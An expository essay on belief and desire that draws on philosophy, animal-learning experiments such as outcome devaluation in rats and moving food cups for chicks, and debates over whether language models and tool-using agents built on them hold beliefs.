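# Beliefs, desires and AI systems: what an agent needs and how one could be built

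## Belief, desire and the production of text

Beliefs and desires are the mental states people most often cite to explain why someone did something. A belief represents how things are, for example that there is a cracker in the box. A desire represents or ranks ways things could be, and moves whoever has it to bring the preferred one about. Philosophers class both as propositional attitudes, and people attribute them to animals almost as readily as to each other. Large language models, the trained networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it harder to say when such attributions are correct. They produce fluent sentences about crackers, stocks and their own wishes, but fluency alone does not show that any state of the system is about crackers, or that anything in the system wants one.

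### Crackers and stocks

Mawhorter (2026), in *What Kinds of Conversations Can You Have With a Parrot?*, an essay critical of the AI industry, compares two conversations with a parrot. The bird can understand the offer of a cracker because it knows what the word "cracker" refers to, and its yes or no can depend on whether it wants one. With luck and the right training, it could also talk about investment portfolios, and its replies might match a banker's word for word and even be good advice. But it would only be following a script, with no state that concerns stocks or bank accounts.

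Mawhorter points out that the parrot's advice can fail in two separate ways. The parrot may run out of relevant lines and squawk something absurd, which a listener would notice. Even if it never runs out, its advice is unconnected to anyone's finances, so nothing makes it good on average. A longer script fixes only the first problem, since the advice still doesn't change with the facts. The bird may well refuse if it sees its owner put a stone where the cracker was, but if the market collapses overnight, it recites the same recommendation as before.

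He then imagines a "cybernetic parrot" with billions of stored exchanges, borrowing the image from the "stochastic parrots" paper that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published in 2021. With so many replies available, the parrot's choice may well depend on the details of the portfolio under discussion, and then some internal state may correspond, loosely, to real holdings. Mawhorter's answer to whether a conversation with it about investments is a real one is "maybe", and he means that answer to apply to language models. He thinks people should avoid consulting these systems unless they have no alternative, so he has no motive to overstate their abilities. He expects that states that track the subject guide some parts of a conversation, that imitation supplies the rest, and that the listener has little means of telling which is which.

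His test for a real conversation is whether the speaker's states correspond to the things the words refer to. In the cracker case, the parrot also wants the cracker. A cybernetic parrot talking about stocks could pass the test, with states that follow the market closely, without caring whether anyone makes money. Producing appropriate words, having a state that tracks the facts, and acting on that state to achieve a goal are three different things.

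### How a language model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It is a network of simple units in layers, and each connection between units has a number attached, its weight. The weights determine how the network turns an input into an output. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as

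P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

The text to the right of the bar is the context: whatever the user typed, plus whatever the model has output so far.

Given the context "The parrot opened the box and found a", the network first converts each token into a long list of numbers. At this stage the list for "box" carries no information about the words around it. Layer by layer, an operation called attention updates each list with information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "box" can reflect that a parrot opened it. The network then uses the list at the final position to compute probabilities for the next token, such as 0.4 for "cracker", 0.2 for "seed" and almost nothing for "mortgage" (the figures are invented). A program selects one of the more likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Producing a paragraph takes several hundred such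 rounds. The weights stay the same throughout, so in a text-only system the rounds differ because the text grows.

Engineers set the weights by training. They first give the network the opening of an existing text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) uses the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* as an example. Given everything up to "unhappy in its own", the network should learn to give "way" a high probability. The training text often runs to trillions of words. The resulting network continues text well but follows instructions poorly, so engineers then train it on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies. Once the system is in use, an ordinary conversation changes the context but not the weights. The context can still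 affect its answers considerably. For example, models often do better at giving Marie Curie's nationality when the prompt first gives those of Einstein and Gandhi.

A language model assigns these probabilities to pieces of text, so they can't be read directly as degrees of belief. If the context is "The cracker is in the" and "box" gets a probability of 0.9, that does not show that the model is 90 per cent confident that the cracker is in the box. "Tin" and "canister" would divide the probability between them even if they named the same object, and "dragon's" might get a high probability in a fairy tale even though dragons don't exist. Millière and Buckner report that the philosophers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street regard the step from token probabilities to confidence in propositions as an intractable "bridging problem".

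It is also a mistake to draw the opposite conclusion, that a network cannot have beliefs because it was trained to predict tokens and therefore does nothing else. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy". Anyone who reasons this way overlooks the later phases of training and confuses the target that shaped a system with a full description of what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, only to find plausible or pleasing continuations. They add that representing the world might be an efficient way to find them, since some internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook. Whether a given model does this depends on the trained network and can't be determined from the training objective alone.

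### Two directions of fit

Discussions of what a researcher would have to find in a system to find a belief usually start with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, the British philosopher who wrote *Intention*. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. As Thompson (1998) puts it in *Intention*, if a list and the basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. The two lists may contain exactly the same words, but they differ in what their owners do about a mismatch.

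Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, and a desire moves the agent to make the world fit it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains the difference in terms of truth and satisfaction. If the box is empty, the parrot's belief that it holds a cracker is false. The parrot's desire that it hold a cracker is unsatisfied, but there may be nothing wrong with the desire.

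*Direction of Fit*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, uses a handshaking robot to show how little may separate belief from desire in a machine. The robot starts with a prior, an internal estimate of how the handshake will go, and one parameter sets how far it revises that estimate as it feels the other person's hand move. When the parameter is low, the robot hardly revises the estimate and forces the hand to follow it, so the estimate behaves like a desire. When the parameter is high, the robot revises the estimate completely and its grip goes limp, so the same estimate behaves like a belief. To identify a belief or desire in an AI system, one therefore has to find out what the system does with a state, as well as which fact or possible outcome the state corresponds to.

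Some philosophers, including Sobel and Copp (2001) in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, doubt that direction of fit can reliably distinguish beliefs from desires. The metaphor is hard to turn into a rule because stubborn people keep beliefs that the evidence contradicts, and people often stop wanting what they see they cannot have. Supposing and fantasising also represent things as being a certain way, but neither is believing. Identifying beliefs therefore requires a further criterion, and the most useful one here is the part they play in action.

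### Maps and dispositions

Ramsey (1929), in *General Propositions and Causality*, called a belief a "map by which we steer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) traces the thought to the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce, for whom beliefs guide our actions. Ramsey applied the image to generalisations such as "all men are mortal", which seem to cover infinitely many cases. Nobody can steer by an infinite map: "Our journey is over before we need its remoter parts." He concluded that such generalisations are rules for judging new cases, of the form "if I meet a φ, I shall regard it as a ψ". For example, a parrot might have a small map of the kitchen and a rule to regard any box that rattles as holding crackers.

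The image implies that something can serve as a belief only if the agent can take it in and use it while acting. A true sentence about the cracker cannot steer the agent if it is in a file that no part of the system ever opens.

A map does not choose a destination, though, and for that the account needs desire. Robert Stalnaker defined the two states together in his book *Inquiry* (1984), in a passage that Goldstein and Levinstein quote. In close paraphrase:

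- To desire that P is to have a disposition to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true.
- To believe that P is to have a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires, whatever they are, if P and one's other beliefs were true.

The "if" clauses allow for mistakes. A parrot that walks to an empty red box may still want a cracker, because it would have got one if the box had been full. The definitions also depend on each other, so a single action never determines both what an animal believes and what it wants. Walking to the red box fits a bird that wants a cracker and believes there is one inside, but it fits equally well a bird that dislikes crackers and believes they are all in the blue box. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change what the animal wants without changing its information, or the reverse, as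 psychologists have long done with rats.

Stalnaker's definition of desire may be too broad. *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), a blog post on the philosopher Graham Oddie, relays the case of Radioman, who has a chip planted in his brain by a demon that makes him turn on a radio within reach whenever he believes he can. He has the disposition Stalnaker describes, but he may see nothing good in having radios on. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) credits to Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, is that a desire must have the function of producing action as well as a tendency to produce it. The definition at the start of this section instead requires a state that represents or ranks outcomes, which Radioman seems to lack. Designers need that requirement in any case, because a disposition is a fact about what a system would do, and to build the system they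 have to put something inside it that makes it do so.

### Why neither state acts alone

Suppose the parrot believes there is a cracker in the red box but has just eaten its fill. It stays on its perch, though the same belief would lead it to the box when it got hungry again. Now suppose the parrot is hungry but has no idea where the crackers are. It may pace or call out, but it has no more reason to open the red box than the blue one. If it is hungry and also believes the cracker is in the red box, it goes there, though a stronger desire can still stop it, such as the desire to keep away from a cat asleep on the lid.

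David Hume held that belief alone never moves anyone to act. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics entry *Direction of Fit* (2013), some philosophers have hoped to ground his claim in the two directions of fit. Others, including John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, think that judging something good can move a person who had no prior desire for it. This dispute is important in ethics but matters little here, because a judgement that ranks outcomes and moves the agent towards the better one functions as a desire.

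How belief and desire lead to the act matters more. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault. The thought makes her nervous, so she serves that way and double faults. Her belief helped cause the serve, and the serve had the result she foresaw, but she did not serve that way in order to lose the point. For an action to be goal-directed, therefore, the agent must choose it because it believes the action will bring about a certain result and because it wants that result.

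By this definition, the parrot's "yes" is a goal-directed action if the bird wants a cracker and says "yes" because it expects to get one. If the trainer rewarded each correct line of the investment speech with a cracker, the bird may well recite its advice in order to be fed. The speech is then goal-directed too, although its goal has nothing to do with stocks. A speaker's goal can be completely unrelated to what the speaker's words are about, and the same could hold for a language model. Goldstein and Levinstein conjecture that a model's varied outputs might all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

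There are two questions here, and answering one may not help answer the other. The easier one is which parts an agent needs in order to act on what it believes and wants, and which of those parts present AI systems have. Goldstein and Levinstein divided this question into whether a system has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. For models from 2024 and earlier, they found a strong case for the representations and inconclusive evidence on the dispositions. The answer also depends on which system one examines because, as Murray Shanahan has stressed, a language model alone is more passive than a program that runs it with tools and a memory. The harder question is whether a system with all of these parts would genuinely believe anything. Some philosophers would be satisfied by the right pattern of behaviour, while others require the right kind of inner states, or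 consciousness, so two people could agree completely on how a system is built and still disagree about whether it has beliefs.

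## How an animal acts on what it believes and wants

A hungry chick's walk to a bowl of food is weak evidence that it believes walking there will get it food, though most people would say that it wants the food and has this belief. A chick whose nervous system simply turned the sight of food into steps towards it would also walk to the bowl and eat. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, argued that nobody can interpret a single episode like this, and that researchers need to study how an animal behaves across a class of situations. The useful situations are those in which the belief and the built-in response would lead to different behaviour, and an experimenter usually has to create them.

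### A food cup that moves away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested forty hungry chicks, only days old, that had learned to eat from a cup. Each chick was put in a narrow runway, where a photoelectric device tracked it and moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For twenty of the chicks the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, but had to walk further than usual. For the other twenty it moved twice as far as they did, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. If one of these chicks walked ten centimetres towards the cup, the cup retreated by twenty and the gap grew by ten, but if the chick walked ten centimetres away, the cup followed by twenty and the gap shrank by ten.

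Half of the chicks in each condition saw only the cup move. The other half stood inside a long box that moved with the cup, so that everything they could see shifted together. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute per trial to reach the food.

| What moved | Success when it moved half as far as the chick | Success when it moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
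| The whole visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

Five of the ten chicks in the last condition never got past the easiest starting point, 7.6 centimetres from the cup. When Hershberger switched the device off at the end, every group reached the food on at least 96 per cent of trials, so weakness or lack of appetite can't explain the failures.

One chick succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials, even with its whole surroundings moving. It kept its head up, faced the side wall and sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape above the cup was directly in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did.

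Hershberger explained the chasing as a control loop, similar to a thermostat. The chick aims to see the food getting larger, and its legs automatically move to reduce the difference between that sight and what it sees. In the reversed runway, each correction makes the difference bigger. On this account, the chick has a goal, but no belief about walking leads it to walk.

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used the chicks in a more general argument in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). If the chicks approached because they believed that approaching would get them food, a hundred trials in which approaching drove the food away should have changed both the belief and the behavior. Most of the chicks kept approaching. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that such approach does not warrant an explanation by belief and desire, even in an ordinary runway where approaching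 does get the food.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still got to the food on about 30 per cent of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied with data from a pigeon. The bird had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. Once the pecking died out, food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice in forty trials. Food that arrives without a peck should weaken a belief that pecking brings food, but here it restarted the pecking.

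The pigeon is better evidence than the chicks. The chicks had hardly walked anywhere before the experiment, and an animal with genuine beliefs might need more than a hundred trials to give up one as basic as "walking towards things brings them closer". Still, both cases make it plausible that an animal can approach food persistently, and successfully in normal surroundings, without the approach depending on its results.

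### The belief criterion and the desire criterion

Heyes and Dickinson proposed that an action has to meet two conditions before anyone explains it by a belief and a desire.

- **The belief criterion:** the action depends on the animal's representation of the causal relation between the action and its outcome. If the action stops producing the outcome, and the animal has had a chance to find this out, it should stop.
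- **The desire criterion:** the action depends on how much the animal values the outcome now. If it no longer wants the outcome, it should stop working for it.

*Actions and Habits* (2018), a chapter on the theory behind these criteria, adds that a change in the outcome's value must affect the action through the animal's knowledge of what the action produces. A rat might avoid a lever only because it associates the lever with a food that made it sick. It would press less, as the desire criterion requires, but no belief about pressing would be involved.

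The criteria are deliberately strict because people readily describe even a sunflower as wanting light. Heyes and Dickinson thought claims about animal beliefs could not be taken seriously until someone specified when they would be wrong. They did not treat a single failed test as conclusive, since the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. An essay in Asterisk on the history of animal cognition describes a misleading failure. Gibbons seemed unable to use tools that experimenters laid on the ground, because their hands are suited to swinging through trees and are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. When the experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them.

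### Making a food unwanted

The standard test of the desire criterion is outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes an outcome unwanted and checks whether the animal at once stops working for it. Adams and Dickinson published the classic version in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food and received another type regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food they had worked for and the control group an aversion to the free food.

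In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe how experimenters gave rats an aversion to sucrose pellets that the rats had earned by pressing a lever. The experimenters paired the pellets several times with injections of lithium chloride, a salt that makes rats ill. Rats that learned to associate the pellets with illness ate fewer of them and, when returned to the lever, pressed it less than the controls did.

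During this last test the lever delivered nothing, which psychologists call testing in extinction. The argument depends on this, because if presses had produced the disgusting pellets, each press would have punished the rat, and it could have learned to stop without predicting anything. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are now bad. The control group had suffered the same illness, so feeling generally unwell or frightened would not account for the difference.

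A later design avoids using illness. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes rats learning in separate sessions to press one lever for food pellets and another for a sugar solution. The experimenter lets each rat have as much as it wants of one of these rewards, then presents both levers together, again without delivering anything. The rat typically presses more on the lever for the other reward. Because the same rat has both levers available, tiredness or a general loss of appetite should affect its pressing on both equally.

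### Longer training and habit

A rat can lose this sensitivity with more training. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 sucrose pellets by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500, then gave some rats in each group an aversion to the pellets. After 100 pellets, the rats with the aversion pressed less than their controls, as in the earlier study. After 500, the rats with the aversion pressed about as much as their controls, even though they rejected the pellets.

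Psychologists call this sort of pressing a habit. The situation triggers the action because the action was rewarded there in the past, whether or not the animal still wants the result. Before the devaluation, an observer watching the two groups press could not have told which rats were acting out of habit.

Dickinson argues that the change happens because a rat that presses steadily, day after day, has almost no experience of not pressing and getting nothing, so it loses track of the difference that pressing makes. This would help explain why animals trained to choose between two actions for two different foods often remain sensitive to devaluation for longer. According to *Actions and Habits*, the goal-directed and habit systems run in parallel and their effects add up, so both may contribute to a given press. One would then expect a test to find pressing reduced but not abolished.

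### Changing what an action produces

Experimenters test the belief criterion by changing the connection between the action and the food while keeping the food's value the same. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* outlines the usual procedure, in which an animal learns to press a lever for a reward and then also starts to receive the same reward without pressing. Suppose that a press brings a pellet one time in twenty, and that the experimenter now also delivers a pellet in one out of every twenty seconds without a press. Food still follows pressing as often as before, so a process that only strengthened whatever came before food would keep the animal pressing. But pressing no longer makes food more likely, and animals typically press less.

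An alternative explanation is that free food fills the animal up or distracts it. *Controlling one's world* (2021) reports an experiment that addresses this in marmosets, a small species of monkey. Each monkey learned two actions, each of which earned a different juice. Testing ran in four-day blocks, with ordinary sessions on the first two days and free juice added on the last two. The free juice was sometimes the one they were working for and sometimes the other one. The marmosets responded less when the free juice matched the earned one than when it didn't. Since both kinds of session included free juice, its mere presence does not explain the difference.

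An experimenter can also swap the outcomes of two actions. In *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*, a 2023 study of rats, the lever that had produced a sweet milk drink began to produce grain pellets, and the lever that had produced pellets began to produce the drink. The rats trained on the new arrangement for five days, with a reward for every twenty presses on average. The experimenters then devalued one food at a time. A rat that has learned the new arrangement should now avoid a lever it used to prefer, so the procedure tests the belief and the desire together.

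### Two ways of choosing a lever

A small calculation shows why these tests distinguish between mechanisms. The left lever gives a cracker with probability 0.8, and the right lever a nut with probability 0.6. The animal values a cracker at 10 and a nut at 8.

An animal that uses means-end selection stores what each lever produces, how likely it is, and separately what each food is worth. When it has to choose, it multiplies:

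left: 0.8 × 10 = 8  
right: 0.6 × 8 = 4.8

It presses the left lever. An animal that uses cached values also presses left, but it stores just one number per lever, 8 and 4.8, built up from past rewards. Nothing in the number 8 indicates that it came from crackers. After each press, the animal moves the number a tenth of the way towards the reward it just received:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

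If the press brings nothing of worth, the stored value therefore drops by a tenth.

Now suppose the cracker becomes worthless. With means-end selection, the left lever's score falls to 0.8 × 0 = 0 before the animal touches it again, so the animal presses the right lever next. With cached values, the left lever's value is still 8, so the animal keeps pressing it. Five unrewarded presses lower the value to 7.2, 6.48, 5.83, 5.25 and then 4.72. The animal then switches, because 4.72 is below the right lever's 4.8.

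In the swap, the cracker is again worth 10, but the left lever now gives the nut with probability 0.6 and the right lever gives the cracker with probability 0.8. If the animal has seen the experimenter move the food containers, means-end selection assigns 4.8 to the left lever and 8 to the right, and the animal immediately switches to the right lever. If it hasn't seen the move, it has to find out by pressing the levers, because it can't work out what they do from what it wants.

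| Situation | Means-end selection, left and right | Cached values, left and right |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 and 4.8 | 8 and 4.8 |
| Cracker worthless, no press yet | 0 and 4.8 | 8 and 4.8 |
| Cracker worthless, after five presses on the left | 0 and 4.8 | 4.72 and 4.8 |
| Cracker worth 10 again, levers visibly swapped, no press yet | 4.8 and 8 | 8 and 4.8 |

An animal that relies on cached values does surprisingly badly after the swap. The left lever still yields an average of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 per press, so its stored value drifts down towards 4.8, not zero. It averages about 5.9 after ten presses and about 5.2 after twenty. On average it never falls below the right lever's stored value of 4.8, so the animal depends on a run of unrewarded presses to make it try the better lever.

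Cached values need very little memory and no calculation of outcomes, and where nothing changes they lead to the same choices as calculating would. An animal that relies on them will also adapt to a devalued food eventually, so experimenters look at what it does before it has any new experience of pressing. Experimenters could put a machine through the same two changes.

Stored values can also produce behaviour that looks like foresight. In two studies, apes and ravens chose a tool that they could use only later. *What can associative learning do for planning?*, a 2018 paper, simulated both studies with a learning model in which the expected value of later states spreads back to the behaviour that leads to them, so that choosing the tool becomes valuable in itself. The model reproduced the main patterns in the results. The apes and ravens may still have been planning, but choosing the right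 tool doesn't show that they were. Devaluing the later reward before the choice would be a more demanding test.

### Learning what a food is worth

Bernard Balleine's work with rats suggests that the calculation is too simple, because it changes the value of a cracker as soon as the animal's needs change. In a 1992 experiment described in *Animal emotion*, he trained well-fed rats to press a lever for protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution, both new to them. He then made some of the rats hungry and tested them without delivering any food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Rats that had previously tasted one of the foods while hungry did press more, in line with its higher value to them.

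The same happens in the other direction. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that rats trained while hungry did not press less when they were less hungry, unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. Balleine and Dickinson call this process incentive learning. A rat has to eat the pellet while hungry to learn that it is worth more in that state, and it later uses this stored value.

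An experimenter who didn't know this could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Heyes and Dickinson describe a researcher who switches rats from hunger to thirst, sees no change in how hard they work for sugar water, and concludes that no desire is involved. But the rats may never have drunk sugar water when thirsty.

The same issue arises with illness. Balleine and Dickinson found in the early 1990s that rats made ill once after drinking sugar solution pressed a lever less only if they had tasted the solution again before being tested. Robert Rescorla then reported that his rats pressed less even without another taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close the action was to the food. In their earlier experiments, the rats had to push a panel to reach the food after pressing the lever, while Rescorla's rats had no panel.

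To test this, they trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Eight rats got the lithium injection immediately after drinking. The other eight got it six hours later, too late for it to devalue the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action, the one closest to the food, less often than the others, but performed the first just as often. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately after drinking, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it made them perform the first action less often but didn't affect the second.

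The researchers concluded that two processes affect the rat's actions. Near the food, the rat's reaction to signals of the food directly affects what it does. Further away, its actions depend on the value it has learned from tasting the food. The earlier action is therefore the better candidate for one driven by a desire in the full sense, although it is slower to reflect a change in the rat's condition. The stored value can be out of date, much like a cached value. But the rat stores it for the sugar and not for the chain or the lever, so one taste can alter every action that the rat expects to lead to sugar.

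### States that describe and command at once

Even if a chick chases a food cup without any belief about what chasing does, something inside it has to register where the cup is. Ruth Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) describes states that could do this, which both represent how things are and direct a response. They are named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both that there is food here and that they should come. A honeybee's dance likewise indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees to it.

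These states have both directions of fit, so the hen's call can be false and can go unfulfilled. Millikan thinks they are more basic than separate beliefs and desires because the animal needs no inference to combine a description with a goal. A state equivalent to "food there, go there" would explain most of what Hershberger's chicks did. It could represent the cup's position accurately, but it represents nothing about the effect of going there, so the chick would have nothing to correct when it failed.

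The philosopher Kim Sterelny asks in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) how animals could have got from states like these to beliefs. A cockroach that runs when it feels the puff of air from a striking toad has a detector that links one cue to one response. Other animals track the same thing by several cues, so they can recognise a predator that they smell but can't see. The next step is what Sterelny calls decoupled representation, in which the animal registers a fact that isn't tied to any particular response and can guide many. A monkey that knows where its rival is might use this to hide food, find an ally or just wait. Sterelny argues that this ability is useful in a world full of competitors and predators, because they hide and mislead, and the best response to them keeps changing.

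By this standard the rat's knowledge of its lever is decoupled, though perhaps only slightly. Unlike the chicks, the rat can act on what it knows or refrain, depending on what it wants. The experiments provide little evidence about whether it could use the same knowledge for anything else. Sterelny also treats wanting separately from believing. An animal might have decoupled information and still be motivated by drives such as hunger and thirst, which make it act without representing any goal. Balleine's results suggest that rats have something beyond drives, since their hunger affected lever pressing only through a value they had learned for a particular food.

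Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for acting that are confined to a specific context. She thinks it is too demanding to require, as some philosophers would, that a belief be available for reasoning about practically anything. The animal's reasons must be coherent and it must be able to make mistakes, but it need not be able to combine each piece of information with every other. A rat that handles levers and pellets sensibly but does very badly elsewhere could therefore have reasons for acting.

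### What exactly the dog believes

Stephen Stich raised a different doubt in 1979. Suppose a dog watches its owner put a meaty bone in its dish and goes over to it. The natural description, that the dog believes there is a meaty bone in the dish, is not quite right. People who believe this know that bones are parts of skeletons, and that a plastic imitation is not a bone however good it smells. The dog knows no anatomy and might accept anything with the right smell and texture. Other descriptions have the same defect, because human words express human concepts. The dog has a state that functions like a belief, yet nobody can say what the belief is, and Stich found it hard to see how something could be a belief without being a belief that something in particular is the case.

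Donald Davidson had a related worry, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* calls the intensionality test. A dog chases a cat and barks up at an oak that happens to be the oldest tree around. A person could believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree, but nothing seems to determine which of these descriptions fits the dog's belief.

One reply to Stich is that dogs can have beliefs that English has no exact words for. When a toddler who calls every four-legged animal a dog points at a sheep and says "dog", she believes something that the adult word doesn't express. An observer can still describe her belief in a roundabout way, as a belief about a large moving thing with four legs, and can likewise describe a dog's belief as one about a chewable, meaty-smelling object.

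The experiments support a more practical reply. As Bennett (1991) also notes in *How to read minds in behavior*, an action alone can't settle both what an animal thinks and what it wants, but devaluation changes only what it wants. A rat that stops pressing the sugar lever after sugar is devalued, but keeps pressing the pellet lever, must have a state that distinguishes the two outcomes. By devaluing foods that differ only in taste, or only in texture, a researcher could learn which differences that state captures. The results would rule out many wrong descriptions of the state, though they would never yield one perfect English sentence.

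The reply works less well for animals that never pass such a test. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could know that a bee's supposed map of its surroundings means anything to the bee, unless the bee acts in ways that are rational given what the map represents. For them, useful behaviour is not enough, because evolution could have produced it without any reasoning by the bee. Millikan, by contrast, thinks evolutionary function determines what a state represents, so for her the bee's dance has definite content whether or not any bee reasons with it. But she does not claim that states of this sort are beliefs, so the two positions are closer than they look. Stich could still insist, perhaps rightly, that a list of the differences a rat responds to falls short of a concept. Even so, "pressing this gives the sweet stuff" is precise enough to predict that a rat that has come to dislike the sweet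 stuff will not press the lever.

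## The component that outputs text and the system that acts

Before testing whether an AI system wants something, an experimenter has to decide what exactly to test, because a name like "ChatGPT" covers both a trained language model and the software around it. This choice doesn't arise with a rat. The model and the software differ in what information they can get and what they can change. Outcome devaluation and contingency change both need a subject that acts and gets results back, and a language model alone does neither.

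### One set of weights in four arrangements

Suppose a grocer wants to know whether any crackers are left on the shelf, and engineers can give him the same language model in four arrangements.

In the simplest case, a user has only the network. He enters "The number of packets of crackers on the shelf is", and the network computes a probability for each possible next token. It may give "three" a higher probability than "zero" because of how such sentences tend to continue, but it has received no information about this shelf. Afterwards, the weights are unchanged and no record of the exchange remains.

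A chatbot runs the network inside two loops. The inner loop picks tokens one at a time until a reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. The chatbot depends on the grocer to check the shelf. If he types that he has just looked and the shelf is empty, later replies can take this into account for as long as the conversation lasts.

In the third arrangement, the program also gives the model a list of commands and checks the model's output for them. When the model outputs a command to search the stock database, the program runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model then continues from the longer text, perhaps with a command to order more crackers. If the order fails, the program adds the error message to the context too, and the model can output a different command next.

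A long-running agent can also save notes in external memory. After the supplier rejects an order on a Monday, the agent might record that the supplier is closed on Mondays. A week later, in a new session whose context contains nothing from the old one, it can read the note and wait until Tuesday.

| Arrangement | What comes in | What persists | What it can change | What feedback returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
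| Network alone | One piece of text | The weights | Nothing | None |
| Chatbot | The user's messages | The weights, and the conversation until it ends | What the user reads | The user's replies |
| Model calling tools in a loop | Instructions and the results of commands | The weights, and the record of the task until it ends | Files, databases, orders | Results and error messages |
| Long-running agent with external memory | All of that, plus saved notes | The weights, and notes that outlast each session | All of that, plus its own notes | Results, including some that arrive days later |

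The weights are identical in every row, so the differences come entirely from the surrounding software. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, warns against crediting a model with what it achieves only with other software. A model connected to a calculator will probably do better at arithmetic than the model alone, and someone who needs a maths tutor has to know whether the praise they heard was for the model alone or for the model with the calculator. The same warning applies to beliefs. If the grocer says that "the model knows the shelf is empty", the claim may be true of the third arrangement, but the weights contain nothing about today's shelf.

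### Shanahan's argument

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) used the distinction to argue that people should be wary of saying language models believe things. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Unlike BOT, Bob could check a map, ask somebody or think it through, and he could change his mind.

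Shanahan first considers the network. The network continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and it continues a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". One answer concerns a real person and the other a character in a novel, but the network finds likely words in both cases. Shanahan thinks that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is completely different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. After all, "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" even though there is no corresponding fact to know.

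This comparison leaves open whether the network contains anything besides word probabilities. Shanahan anticipates the objection that training might have produced internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge. He replies that, whatever those mechanisms are, the network can't check its words against anything outside the text. His case therefore depends on the premise that something can have beliefs about the shared world only if it can update its beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world.

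A network alone can't meet this requirement, so Shanahan thinks it is a mistake even to ask whether it has beliefs in the full sense. The question does make sense for a whole system, though his answer for BOT is no. If a system regularly consulted Wikipedia and corrected itself, he thinks it would be more natural to describe it in terms of belief. He points out that a system that takes images as well as text can still rely on the wrong evidence. For example, it may call a picture "a dog" because of a kennel that often appears in pictures of dogs.

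The most capable system Shanahan discusses is SayCan, a robot from 2022 that carries out household requests. When the robot is asked to clear up a spill, its language model scores possible actions, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to estimate which actions are feasible at that moment, and the robot attempts the action with the best combination of usefulness and feasibility. He was still cautious about saying SayCan knew things, because it had only a small set of simple actions and its language model had learned from text alone.

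In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains what he meant when he wrote that these models do not literally have beliefs. He meant that "belief" may be the wrong word for what a model outputs, even where it would be the right word if a person had said the same thing. Some readers took him to mean that a language model is just a next-token predictor and that nothing built on one could ever have beliefs. He rejects this interpretation and regrets some of his wording. Following the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he asks when it is appropriate to use a word and makes no claim about what belief ultimately is.

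In his later paper, Shanahan explains that action matters so much to him because people learned to use the word "belief" for living creatures that find things out and then behave differently. Someone who is asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look inside and answer, but a simple chatbot can't. Adding images, then tools, then a robot body or an avatar in a virtual world brings a system closer to such creatures, and at each step Shanahan sees less need for caution about using the word.

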